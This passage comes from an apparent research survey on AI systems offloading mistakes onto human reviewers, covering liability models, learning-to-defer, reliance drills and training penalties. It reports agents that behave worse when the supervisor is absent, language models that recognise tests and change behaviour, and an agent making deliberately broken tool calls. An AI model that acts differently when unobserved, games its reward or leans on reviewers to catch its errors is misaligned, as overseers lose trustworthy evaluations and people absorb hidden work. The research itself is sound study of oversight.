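Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, links the idea to early work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and points out that it depends on the assumption that either party can prevent the accident alone. That often isn't true of AI mistakes, because a developer's tests prevent some faults and a user's checks catch others.

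Suppose a fault in a code assistant's work costs 1,000. The developer can spend 20 on testing, and the user can spend 30 on checking.

| Who takes care | Chance of a harmful fault | Cost of care | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 5% | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| User only | 5% | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 1% | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Taking care costs the developer less than the user, but the total cost is lowest when both take care. Whether they do depends on who pays for the faults. If the user bears the loss, the developer has no reason to test, and the total cost is 80. If the developer always compensates the user in full, the user has no reason to check, a case of moral hazard, and the total cost is 70.

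Shavell describes several rules that give both parties a reason to be careful. Under one, the developer pays unless the user took less care than the courts require. A user who skips the check saves 30 but bears an average loss of 50. A developer who skips the tests saves 20, but average compensation rises from 10 to 50. So both take care, and the total is 60. This works only if the courts know how much checking is worthwhile, which requires knowing how the risk depends on both parties' care.

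Even when one party could prevent an accident alone, the parties may not know which of them can do so more cheaply. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that both may then take too little care. Each party's precautions also protect the other from having to pay, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other. A fine for careless conduct avoids this problem because it applies whether or not an accident follows, although the paper's argument assumes an ideal regulator.

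They find that the legal doctrine of *last clear chance*, which holds whoever could have acted last responsible, generally doesn't solve the problem. If it were applied to AI, the reviewer or the driver would usually be responsible, even if the system could have avoided the mistake with far less effort.

### Learning to defer

Engineers can decide in advance how to divide work between a system and a person. In *learning to defer*, a system learns both to answer and to recognise when to hand a case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed this as an extension of rejection learning, in which a system can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Learning to defer also takes into account who will decide instead, since there is little point in passing a case to someone who will get it wrong.

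Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which chooses between that answer and the person's. In the simplest version, a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, whether it came from the system or the person. Engineers can also add a price c for each handover. The average loss is then lowest if the system hands over a case whenever

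P(person is right) − c ≥ P(system is right)

If c is zero, the system hands over every case in which the person is at least as likely as the system to be right, no matter how small the person's advantage is or how long they take.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices. The clerk gets 98% of them right and needs 4 minutes for each. The software gets 97% of the 600 printed invoices right, 90% of the 300 scanned ones and 60% of the 100 handwritten ones. Each wrong entry takes 100 minutes to correct later, so the 4 minutes the clerk spends on an invoice should count as 0.04 errors.

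| Price for asking | Invoices handed over | Errors | Minutes of checking | Total minutes, including corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.04 | 400 | 26 | 1,600 | 4,200 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 5,400 |
| Never ask | 0 | 88 | 0 | 8,800 |

If there is no penalty for passing invoices to the clerk, the software passes on printed ones, and the clerk spends 2,400 minutes on them to prevent six errors that would have taken only 600 minutes to correct. If the penalty is 0.10, the software keeps scanned invoices that it should have passed on.

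Mozannar and Sontag's results show how much work a model can leave to people when it isn't penalized for asking them. They tested their method on small photographs, with a simulated person whose answers came from real people's labels and were right 95.22% of the time. Without a penalty, the combined system was right 96.29% of the time, but the model handled only 51.67% of the images itself. With a simpler method, which compared separate confidence scores for the model and the person, the model handled 79.48% of the images and the system was right 95.09% of the time.

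For every 1,000 images, the new method handed about 278 more to people than the simpler method did, and it made 12 fewer errors. That is about 23 extra human decisions for each error avoided, which may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting holiday photos.

The method can also give less weight in training to cases that the person gets right, so that a model with limited capacity concentrates on the others. In simulations with very simple models, ignoring those cases altogether made the combined system 6.39 percentage points more accurate, on average, than the method using separate confidence scores. This supports leaving some mistakes to people, but a model trained this way relies on the person and shouldn't be expected to handle those cases alone.

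### When the person gets tired

Setting the right penalty for relying on a person isn't enough if the system misjudges how reliable that person is. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral methods assume a person's reliability never changes. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

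If the clerk's accuracy falls from 98% to 92% during the day, the software should stop handing over scanned invoices. Even with the fair deduction of 0.04 for each handover, the clerk's score is now only 0.88, below the software's 0.90. Mou and colleagues' method adjusts for such changes using the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. That record covers only the cases the person received, and someone has to check which answers were right.

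Handing cases to a person can tire them out. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Their system counts the cases it has handed over and learns how each one affects the person's later accuracy. They also set upper and lower limits on the person's workload and penalise the system during training for going outside them.

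Both methods improved accuracy, but the people in the tests were simulated. Mou and colleagues based some of their simulated people on the records of real annotators, while Zhang and colleagues used a formula in which performance first improves and then declines. Real people may tire less predictably than simulated ones.

### Why the most accurate model may not make the best team

So far the system has chosen which cases to hand over. Often the person chooses instead, after seeing the system's recommendation and how confident it is. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a person who either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. The team earns 1 for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one, and solving a case costs λ in effort. If the person solves cases correctly with probability a, it pays to accept a recommendation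 when the system's confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the person ignores the recommendation and the team earns 0.5, so the system's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter.

Suppose one model is 95% sure of its answer in 50 of every 100 cases and 74% sure in the rest. If its confidence is justified, it is right 84.5% of the time. A second model is 95% sure in 70 cases and can only guess in the other 30, so it is right 81.5% of the time. The team earns 70 points with the first model and 78 with the less accurate second one, because the person has 20 fewer cases to solve.

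Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for the team's expected payoff. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, the actual payoff fell.

For credit risk and reoffending, the new training lowered the team's payoff from about 0.57 and 0.52, respectively, to 0.50, which is what a perfect person earns by solving every case alone. Accuracy dropped to about 50%. The models had apparently become so unsure that the person did all the work, even though the training objective penalized that work.

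This happened because the training objective estimated the team's payoff from the model's stated confidence, and that estimate didn't match what the team earned. Accuracy and teamwork can still conflict, but engineers need to measure the person's actual workload and results.

### When a handover becomes offloading

It is reasonable for software to leave doubtful cases to a person when it marks them and the person has time to check them. Suppose software processes 1,000 invoices and marks 400 as doubtful, and a clerk has four minutes for each marked invoice. The software and the clerk are then both doing work they are suited to. If the software enters its best guesses without marking them, it does the same amount of work, but the clerk has to search all 1,000 invoices for the mistakes or let them through.

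The motorist who brakes for a merging robotaxi was never told that the car was relying on them to brake. Composer's users knew when it asked them a question, but its reward included no penalty for taking up their time, so it asked too often. The safety driver in Tempe had agreed to take over, but the car didn't alert her in time.

People also need enough practice to use the time they get. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and an alarm alerted them. They had more than four minutes before the plane hit the sea, and they needed to lower the nose. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and one of them pulled the nose up.

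The plane's design made recovery harder, and all 228 people on board died. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

### Who gets the blame?

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

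After the Air France crash, American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

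Elish finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off backup pumps and part of the reactor core melted. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

The person nearest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

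Elish chose well-known accidents to explain the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Elish also acknowledges that the operators made real mistakes. The argument is about public blame rather than legal liability, but the two can influence each other. A company that can shift either one to its users has less reason to improve its system.

### How liability affects developers and experts

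*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to examine who should pay when an AI system's false output leads to harm. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that could harm someone else. The AI recommends one of them. A reliable output is correct, while an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the output, but a check catches an unreliable one only some of the time. The developer can invest in accuracy, but buyers can't see how much it invests.

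If the expert is liable, the expert checks whenever checking benefits society on balance. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for accuracy that buyers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but an expert with little reputation at stake stops checking and takes too many risks. An expert with a lot at stake may check too much or avoid a risk worth taking.

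The model also contains a version of the delivery robot's problem. Suppose the risky option would cause harm 30% of the time, the harm costs 20, and the developer is liable. If nobody checks the AI's recommendations, raising its reliability by one percentage point saves the developer 0.03 per case in expected damages. If the expert's checks catch 80% of unreliable outputs, the same improvement saves only 0.006, so the developer has much less reason to improve the system.

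A developer can reasonably invest somewhat less in accuracy when an expert checks the system's output, because accuracy then matters less. But De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may cut accuracy too far, since it ignores what the expert gains from a better system. A more capable expert can therefore lead to a worse AI system, even when everyone acts rationally.

Making the expert liable can work better than making the developer liable when the AI's accuracy is intermediate, where checking is valuable and only a liable expert would do it. Once the AI is accurate enough that checking isn't worthwhile, making the developer liable is better because it still encourages investment.

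De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked. This leads experts to check too much, sometimes just to shift liability. When the AI is so accurate that nobody checks, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Splitting the damages gives both sides some incentive, but raising one side's share weakens the other's incentive. *Sharing Residual Liability* examines similar compromises for accidents in general, where the law has traditionally left the remaining loss entirely with one side.

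In the model, the conflict disappears if buyers can see how accurate the AI is. The expert can then be liable for all the harm, and the developer still invests because buyers will pay more for accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues note that Hay and Spier reached a similar result for ordinary products in 2005, as long as users can afford to pay for the harm they cause. If they can't, it may help to make the manufacturer cover the rest.

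These conclusions come from a theoretical model whose experts are more dependable than real ones. They correctly anticipate how accurate the AI is, never reject a reliable output by mistake, and catch the same share of unreliable outputs every time they check. The recruiters and radiologists in the earlier experiments did not behave like this. If people check less effectively as an AI improves, making them liable may protect less than the model predicts.

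## How can offloading be detected?

Engineers can look for offloading by testing a system without its usual human help, and by recording its mistakes separately from people's corrections. Most performance scores count the harm that remains after people have stepped in, so they measure the combined performance of the system and the people correcting it.

Suppose two code assistants each complete 1,000 tasks, and each repair takes a person 20 minutes.

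| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |
| Mistakes | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes that people repair | 95 | 5 |
| Mistakes that do harm | 5 | 5 |
| Hours of repair work | 31.7 | 1.7 |

Both assistants have a harm rate of 0.5%, but people spend 19 times as long fixing A's work. A is also more dangerous if its reviewers become complacent. If they caught only half of its mistakes, 50 would do harm instead of 5.

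Scores for unaided work also don't always show how much help a system will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. The researchers then looked for the rule that would send the fewest answers to a clinician while making the combined system 76% reliable. A clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

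Finding out whether training made a system less careful takes an experiment. A heavy workload for the people who catch its mistakes doesn't prove offloading, because the mistakes may have been hard to avoid.

### Training with and without rescues

The best evidence comes from the test that defines learned reliance. An experimenter trains some copies of a system with rescues and others without, then removes all help and compares how often the two groups take precautions. The driving and Snake experiments were rough versions of this test, with too few training runs to rule out chance.

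Precautions are easier to compare than harmful mistakes because they are more common. Suppose one policy runs the available tests on 90% of tasks and another on 80%. With about 200 tasks per policy, the experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the policies make harmful mistakes on 0.5% and 1% of tasks, the experimenter needs about 4,700 tasks per policy to have the same chance of detecting that difference. Two training runs can also differ by luck, so the experimenter has to repeat the training several times.

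Training copies of a system at several catch rates is more informative than a single comparison. By the earlier calculation, the delivery robot should learn the careful route if its supervisor catches less than 82.6% of failures and the fast route if the supervisor catches more. If copies trained at 50% and 80% took the careful route and copies trained at 90% and 95% took the fast one, that would be strong evidence that the rescues caused the difference.

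Only someone who controls the training can run this test. Training a large language model twice from scratch would usually cost too much, but a company could copy the model just before the stage that uses reviewed work and run that stage both ways. This would miss any reliance the model learned earlier.

### Taking the help away

A company can also test a finished system where its mistakes do no real damage. For a code assistant, engineers could make a copy of the company's software, install every change the assistant submits without reviewing any of them, and then run recorded customer requests through the copy. If the copy fails more often than the reviewed version does, the additional failures show how much harm the reviewers had been preventing.

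They don't show why the assistant makes those mistakes. Skipping an easy precaution would be a sign of offloading, but engineers still wouldn't know whether the assistant had learned to skip it because people caught its mistakes.

Chatrath and colleagues point out that engineers can use saved runs instead of running a new trial when a person only accepts or rejects finished work. When an intervention changes what happens next, engineers have to run or simulate the task again.

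*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replays to judge interventions. An AI supervisor watches an agent in a simulated back office and sees each irreversible action just before it takes effect. The supervisor can replace one of these actions, and the agent then continues alone. It loses credit for letting a mistake through or for breaking work that would have succeeded. Replaying a run without the intervention gives an estimate of what the intervention prevented, which normally can't be observed. Agents don't always act the same way twice, so a single replay may mislead.

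### Changing how much help the system expects

An experimenter who can't retrain a language model can give it the same task several times and vary what it is told about review. The experimenter might tell it in one prompt that nobody will check the work, in another that reviewers catch half of all mistakes, and in a third that they catch nearly all. The costly-checking game similarly varied how much a player gave up by being careful.

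Prompts used to test for offloading should differ only in the level of oversight they describe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a role and tone. In one pair, an assistant for planning fitness events is told either that every interaction is audited before delivery or that users receive its answers unfiltered. The researchers used eight phrasings for each level of oversight, which makes a result less likely to depend on one choice of words. They also trained a control model to behave well under the low-oversight prompts, to check whether a detection method raised false alarms.

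This test can miss learned reliance, because a model trained to rely on people may keep doing so whatever the prompt says. It therefore works best on pairs of models, one trained with people catching its mistakes and the other without.

Changing the actual catch rate has no immediate effect on a fixed policy that can't tell how closely people are checking, but it can affect a system that keeps learning from use, as Composer does. A company could increase review for some projects, train a separate version on them, and see whether it becomes more or less careful than a version trained under the usual review.

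### The Absent Supervisor test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an early test of whether supervision changes an agent's behaviour. In this test, called Absent Supervisor, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. It can take a shortcut across a yellow tile, but it loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see which ones.

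Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long way every time. They measured this with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that deducted the 30 points whether or not the supervisor was present. Both agents they tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The paper compares the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

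This supervisor punishes the agent but never rescues it, so the agent is more careful when supervised. An agent that relied on rescues would be less careful when supervised. Suppose the tile causes 30 points of damage unless a supervisor is there to prevent it. The agent would then earn the most reward by taking the shortcut only when supervised, and comparing supervised with unsupervised episodes would reveal this.

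That comparison fails if the agent can't tell whether a supervisor is present. With supervision in half the episodes, stepping on the tile loses the agent an average of 15 points, so it shouldn't take a shortcut that saves fewer than 15 steps. With supervision in 95% of episodes, the average loss is only 1.5 points, and the agent should take any shortcut that saves two steps or more. It would then behave identically with and without a supervisor, although it had learned to depend on one. Detecting the reliance would require training another copy without rescues.

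### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often detect that they are being tested, even without an explicit signal. A model might then be unusually careful, which would hide its reliance on reviewers. Or it might be less careful than usual because, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested led to less. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight reasoning models, in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect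 on the models' answers.

Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test is an unreliable way to check whether the model recognised it, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats the number of mentions as a lower bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

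An AI system may be more careful than usual when it recognises a test. This mainly weakens tests that withdraw help or change what a prompt says about review. Comparing copies trained with and without people catching their mistakes is somewhat more reliable, since both copies may recognise the test, but the difference between them could still disappear if recognition makes both careful. Engineers should therefore compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary work. If an assistant runs the available checks on 95% of trial tasks but only 70% of similar real ones, the trial is a poor guide to how it ordinarily behaves.

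### What to record in normal use

The most important step is to record proposed actions and executed actions separately. For a code assistant, this means saving the version it first submitted, any commands that a shield blocked, and the version that people merged. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, and whether anyone found a fault during review, before release or after release. The paper rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same output.

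Such a log might look like this for six changes by a code assistant. The minutes include time spent checking, answering questions and making repairs.

| Change | Assistant's proposal | Ran the tests? | What happened next | Human minutes | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date format | Correct | Yes | Reviewer approved it | 4 | No |
| Refunds | Wrong for partial refunds | No | Reviewer rewrote four lines | 25 | Yes |
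| Database clean-up | Delete a table still in use | Yes | Shield blocked the command and a developer chose the right table | 6 | Yes |
| Tax rule | Correct, after asking the user a question | Yes | Reviewer approved it | 3 | No |
| Search page | Fails on accented names | Yes | Reviewer approved it; a customer complained 12 days later and a developer fixed it | 45 | Yes |
| Login message | Correct | No | Reviewer changed the wording to suit a personal preference | 8 | No |

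All six changes were merged, so the project's history shows six successes. If rescued failures count as failures, there were three successes. People spent 91 minutes on the six changes. The tax question isn't a failure if the team had agreed that users would settle such cases, but the time it took still counts.

The refund change is a clear case of offloading if the skipped test takes seconds and would have caught the fault. The tests missed the search fault, so it looks more like an ordinary error. To classify the database command, engineers would need to know how easily the assistant could have checked whether the table was in use.

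Blocked commands and repaired drafts are near misses, like the hard braking a robotaxi could record in nearby traffic. They allow a first estimate of the catch rate, which will usually be too high. On the day of the last merge, this log contained two known mistakes, both caught, for a catch rate of 100%. The customer's complaint later revealed a third mistake that had been missed, which lowered the rate to 67%.

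### Measuring the human effort

Few companies record how long people spend checking AI work, so researchers often estimate it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, measures the time from when a change is opened to when someone other than its author first approves it. This time includes any the author spends finishing the code. The researchers also couldn't tell from the records whether reviewers had read every line, so they asked the startup's two engineers.

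*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) counts comments and reviews rather than measuring time to merge, because the counts reflect maintainers' attention more directly. Neither measure captures silent reading, and a low number can mean either good code or superficial review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' changes spent less time in review than human-written ones and received fewer comments per changed line.

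A workload score can even improve because people have stopped looking. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses a simulated overseer that watches less often as its trust in the agent grows. The score for the overseer's burden is

(W + cI) / N

where N is the number of runs, W is how many the overseer watches, I is how many interventions it makes, and c, the cost of an intervention, is 2. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail. An overseer that watches them all and intervenes in every failure has a burden of 1.2. One that watches five good runs has a burden of 0.05, but all ten failures get through. The study reports the number of failures alongside the score.

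*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes dividing the work of supervising an agent by the work of doing the task without it. The measure combines how often people intervene, how long they spend supervising, how difficult their decisions are and the burden of accountability. A result above 1 means the agent makes more work than it saves. If developers would have needed 180 minutes to write the six changes in the log themselves, the 91 minutes they spent give a ratio of about 0.51 for time alone.

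Changes in these measures over time can mislead if the work has also changed. In SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, the share of agents' code that survived into a saved version rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September. But by then Baumann and colleagues had added several hundred projects, and the share of sessions using Claude Code had fallen from 85% to 68.8%, so better agents may explain little of the rise.

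### Following errors found later

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched the 30 days after a change was merged for another change that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. They then had people and a language model check whether the later change repaired a fault from the original.

Of 4,505 changes by coding agents, 22.9% had a possible fix (a later fix to the same files), but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Counting every possible fix would therefore have overstated the problem about fivefold. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. Half of the first fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

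Among confirmed fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the change submitted 69.6% and people submitted 27.4%. A person may have noticed the fault and asked the agent to repair it, so these figures don't show how many of their own mistakes agents found. They also exclude faults that nobody fixed within 30 days. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better.

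Counting reversed changes is easier but less informative, because developers also reverse changes when they reorganise or redesign a program (*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, 2026).

### Estimating what reviewers miss

Logs contain only the mistakes that somebody eventually found. To estimate how many a reviewer misses, a company can ask a second person to check the same work independently. If the second reviewer finds 15 mistakes and the first had already found 12 of them, the first reviewer's estimated catch rate is 80%. The true rate is probably lower, because some mistakes are hard for both to spot.

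A reviewer's catch rate can be low because the agent's work is hard to check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring how often people correctly judge an agent's work, and treat this rate as partly a property of the agent. They found that agents' code changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to check.

Another option is to plant a known number of mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *reliance drill*. An organisation deliberately makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether people accept advice on problems they would have solved better alone. In the paper's example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical error. The software can block these drafts from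 being sent, and a doctor who tries to send one learns of the mistake at once.

It takes about 100 drills to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. At one drill per 1,000 emails, twenty doctors who each answer 50 emails a day would need 100 working days to complete that many, so drills this rare can measure a department's catch rate but not an individual doctor's.

### Do reliance drills work?

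Hunter and colleagues outlined a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but didn't run it. Experiments with planted errors show that drills can reveal poor checking, but there is less evidence that drills improve checking.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for a drill.

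The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a drill's result depends heavily on which mistakes the organisers plant. Any increase in alertness may also be brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks in the two groups weren't all the same.

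Drills can also change the catch rate they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 more screens that all contained a T, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, without more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making Ts feel more common, and it was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones. Planting refund errors might therefore do little to help reviewers find security faults.

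Airports have long used something similar. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and regulators in many countries require this practice. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the exercise less effective.

The largest related study, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, is less encouraging about drills as training. It covered ten simulated scam emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Training people who clicked on a link reduced later failures by only 2% on average. The share who clicked ranged from 1–2% for some emails to over 30% for others, so a falling failure rate might only mean that the latest email was easier to recognise.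 An organisation needs an untrained control group to tell whether the training caused the fall.

Drills with visible errors also don't measure whether reviewers catch omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a legal brief that leaves out an important precedent. Nothing in the text points to the gap, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research. A drill that plants only false citations could make a law firm's checking look much better than it is.

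Planted mistakes can cause harm if the safeguards fail, and staff may resent working where any document might contain one. Hunter and colleagues also warn that people may become too distrustful of good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and letting doctors suspend drills during emergencies. Where a single misleading output could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

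## How can training prevent it?

Engineers can base the training score on what the system did by itself, not on how the task ended after people had helped. This means deducting points for help, keeping failures in the training data even when people fixed them, and giving the system no credit for other people's work. Experiments, mostly in simulation, support parts of this approach. The main danger is that a system that loses points for being corrected may learn to avoid corrections rather than mistakes.

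### Charging for takeovers

The simplest penalty applies each time a person steps in. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, trained robots with no other reward. The step just before a takeover scores −1 and every other step scores 0. They reason that it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than learn to slam on the brakes.

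Penalizing a system when a person takes over worked two to three times as well on average in simulated tasks as the best methods that imitate the person's corrections, and its lead grew as the corrections got worse. But it depends on people stepping in at informative moments. When Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with four people supervising simulated robots, the robots failed to learn within the allotted number of steps, probably because people tend to take over once progress has stalled, so the penalty falls on a step well after the mistake.

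Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use software to decide when to step in. The software has a backup policy μ, such as one that brakes. It overrides action a in state s when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

Q̄(s, a) is the estimated risk of ending up in an unsafe state if the robot takes action a and the backup then takes over. Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup takes over immediately, and η is the tolerated difference between the two. After an override, the backup brings the robot to safety, but the learning algorithm treats the episode as having ended at the override with a score of −1, so nothing the backup achieves afterwards affects the score.

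This works only if the robot always has some action that wouldn't trigger an override. Suppose the delivery robot can't stop by itself at the danger point. If each overridden trip ends with a score of −1, the fast route is still worth about 8.4, compared with 8 for the careful route, because the other trips make up for the occasional penalty. The robot would switch to the careful route only if an overridden trip scored below about −5.3.

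Wagener and colleagues prove that a policy trained well under their rule will be nearly as safe as the backup, even without the overrides. The policy will perform worse if the best policy would often have triggered an override. In two simulated robot tasks, their method caused far fewer safety violations during training than the standard alternatives.

In one experiment, a simple rule based on the height of one body part prevented every violation while a simulated running robot was being trained, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Versions of the rule that looked several steps ahead produced robots that stayed safe. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left the robot with no acceptable action in some situations.

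### Charging for users' time

A code assistant can take up a user's time without anyone overriding it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalties for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, and a general penalty for long runs:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)<sup>1−q</sup> − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the text the model processes or writes, its tool calls and its turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, chosen here for simplicity, the penalty is x/(1 + x), so the first unit of length adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds only about 0.01. Cursor wants to encourage quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones.

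This penalizes the agent's effort, which only partly overlaps with the user's effort. The penalty includes ten minutes of computing while the user is at lunch, but not the ten minutes the user later spends looking for a mistake.

Lowering the score for each round of review would come closer to preventing this reliance. *WebSeer* (2025) does something similar for an agent that searches the web. It multiplies the score for a correct answer by α once for every answer the agent submits. If engineers did this for code review with α = 0.9, a change accepted in the first round would score 0.9, and one accepted in the third would score about 0.73.

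The advantage of multiplying over subtracting is that the score never falls below zero, so attempting a task can't score worse than doing nothing. But a failed attempt scores zero however much time people spent on it, so the agent has no reason to give up early on a hopeless task.

### Keeping failures in the data

Cursor stopped Composer from deliberately making broken tool calls by keeping those calls in training as negative examples. The same principle applies to runs that hit a time or length limit. Some training methods leave these runs out, which hides failures just as deleting the delivery robot's rescued trips did.

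*FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent with this kind of exclusion switched off, so every unsolved task scores zero, even if the agent ran out of time. A solved task scores 0.5 if the run hit a limit, and up to 1 otherwise. The length penalty applies only to tasks solved without hitting a limit, so the agent gains nothing by failing quickly.

Work that a reviewer had to correct should also count as a failure in training. If a reviewer fixes a refund calculation, for example, the training data should keep the faulty draft, marked as a failure, alongside the corrected version.

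### Withdrawing help during training

Some failures are missing because the help prevented them. In a simulator, engineers can supply them by withdrawing the help before training ends.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of withdrawing a safeguard during training. Their agents crossed grids with traps or moving robots, without seeing everything. A shield blocked unsafe moves for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The researchers then either removed it at once or applied it with a probability that shrank from 1 to 0. As they used the shield less often, unsafe choices began to lower the agents' reward.

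| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over six tasks. The low count during gradual removal is partly due to the shield, which was still blocking some moves. The difference after training, 5 violations against 502, is better evidence that the agents had learned to manage without it. But gradual removal didn't eliminate violations, and even 27 could be too many on a public road. The tasks were also set in small simulated worlds where the shield had been perfect.

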